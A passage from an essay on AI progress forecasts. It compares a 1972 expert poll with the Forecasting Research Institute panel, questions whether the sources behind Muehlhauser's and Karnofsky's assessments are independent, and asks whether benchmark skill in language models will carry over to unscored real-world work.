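The two polls are not directly comparable. The 1972 poll asked about the intelligence of an adult human. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most members of its panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming that they do so before 2100, and its definition requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals. The share of experts on the panel who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome for AI rose from 38% to 53%. Company leaders still expect faster progress than the panel does. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent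 AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts the panel's expectations with those of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Simon was similarly more optimistic than Michie's respondents, so the leaders' enthusiasm is not a new signal.

Of these writers, only Muehlhauser examines 1956–1974 closely, reading the predictions in their original context. Karnofsky relies on that work but gives it one row of a summary table, and that row is almost entirely quotations from Muehlhauser. He acknowledges that outside experts had not reviewed the study, although they had reviewed most of the other reports he used. Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and Matthews have all worked for the same grant-maker, so their agreement that AI deserves serious attention is not independent. Muehlhauser's study dates from 2016, before the language models that now provide the strongest evidence.

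### What divides the three views

People who hold these views mostly accept the same facts about the 1960s, and they could also agree on next year's test scores. Erdil and Lifland disagree mainly about whether skill at tasks with clear scores will carry over to work that has none. Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt that it will, which is that a benchmark for AI research has quick feedback and few things going on at once, while real research can involve millions of lines of code. Revenue is some evidence that the skill will carry over, because customers pay for help with messy work as well as tidy work.

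Wang's programs proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, but that skill did not carry over to anything else. Learning by self-play, which Samuel tried on checkers in 1959, later worked for both chess and shogi with a single method. A forecaster who thinks language models are like Wang's programs should expect progress to slow as the checkable problems run out, while one who thinks they are like Samuel's learning method should expect progress to spread to work that is harder to score.

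Muehlhauser and Karnofsky disagree with the Archive about how much a single historical episode can prove. Better evidence about today's models would not settle that question, but it would make the answer less important, because forecasters who can learn more from current systems need to rely less on what happened to earlier ones.
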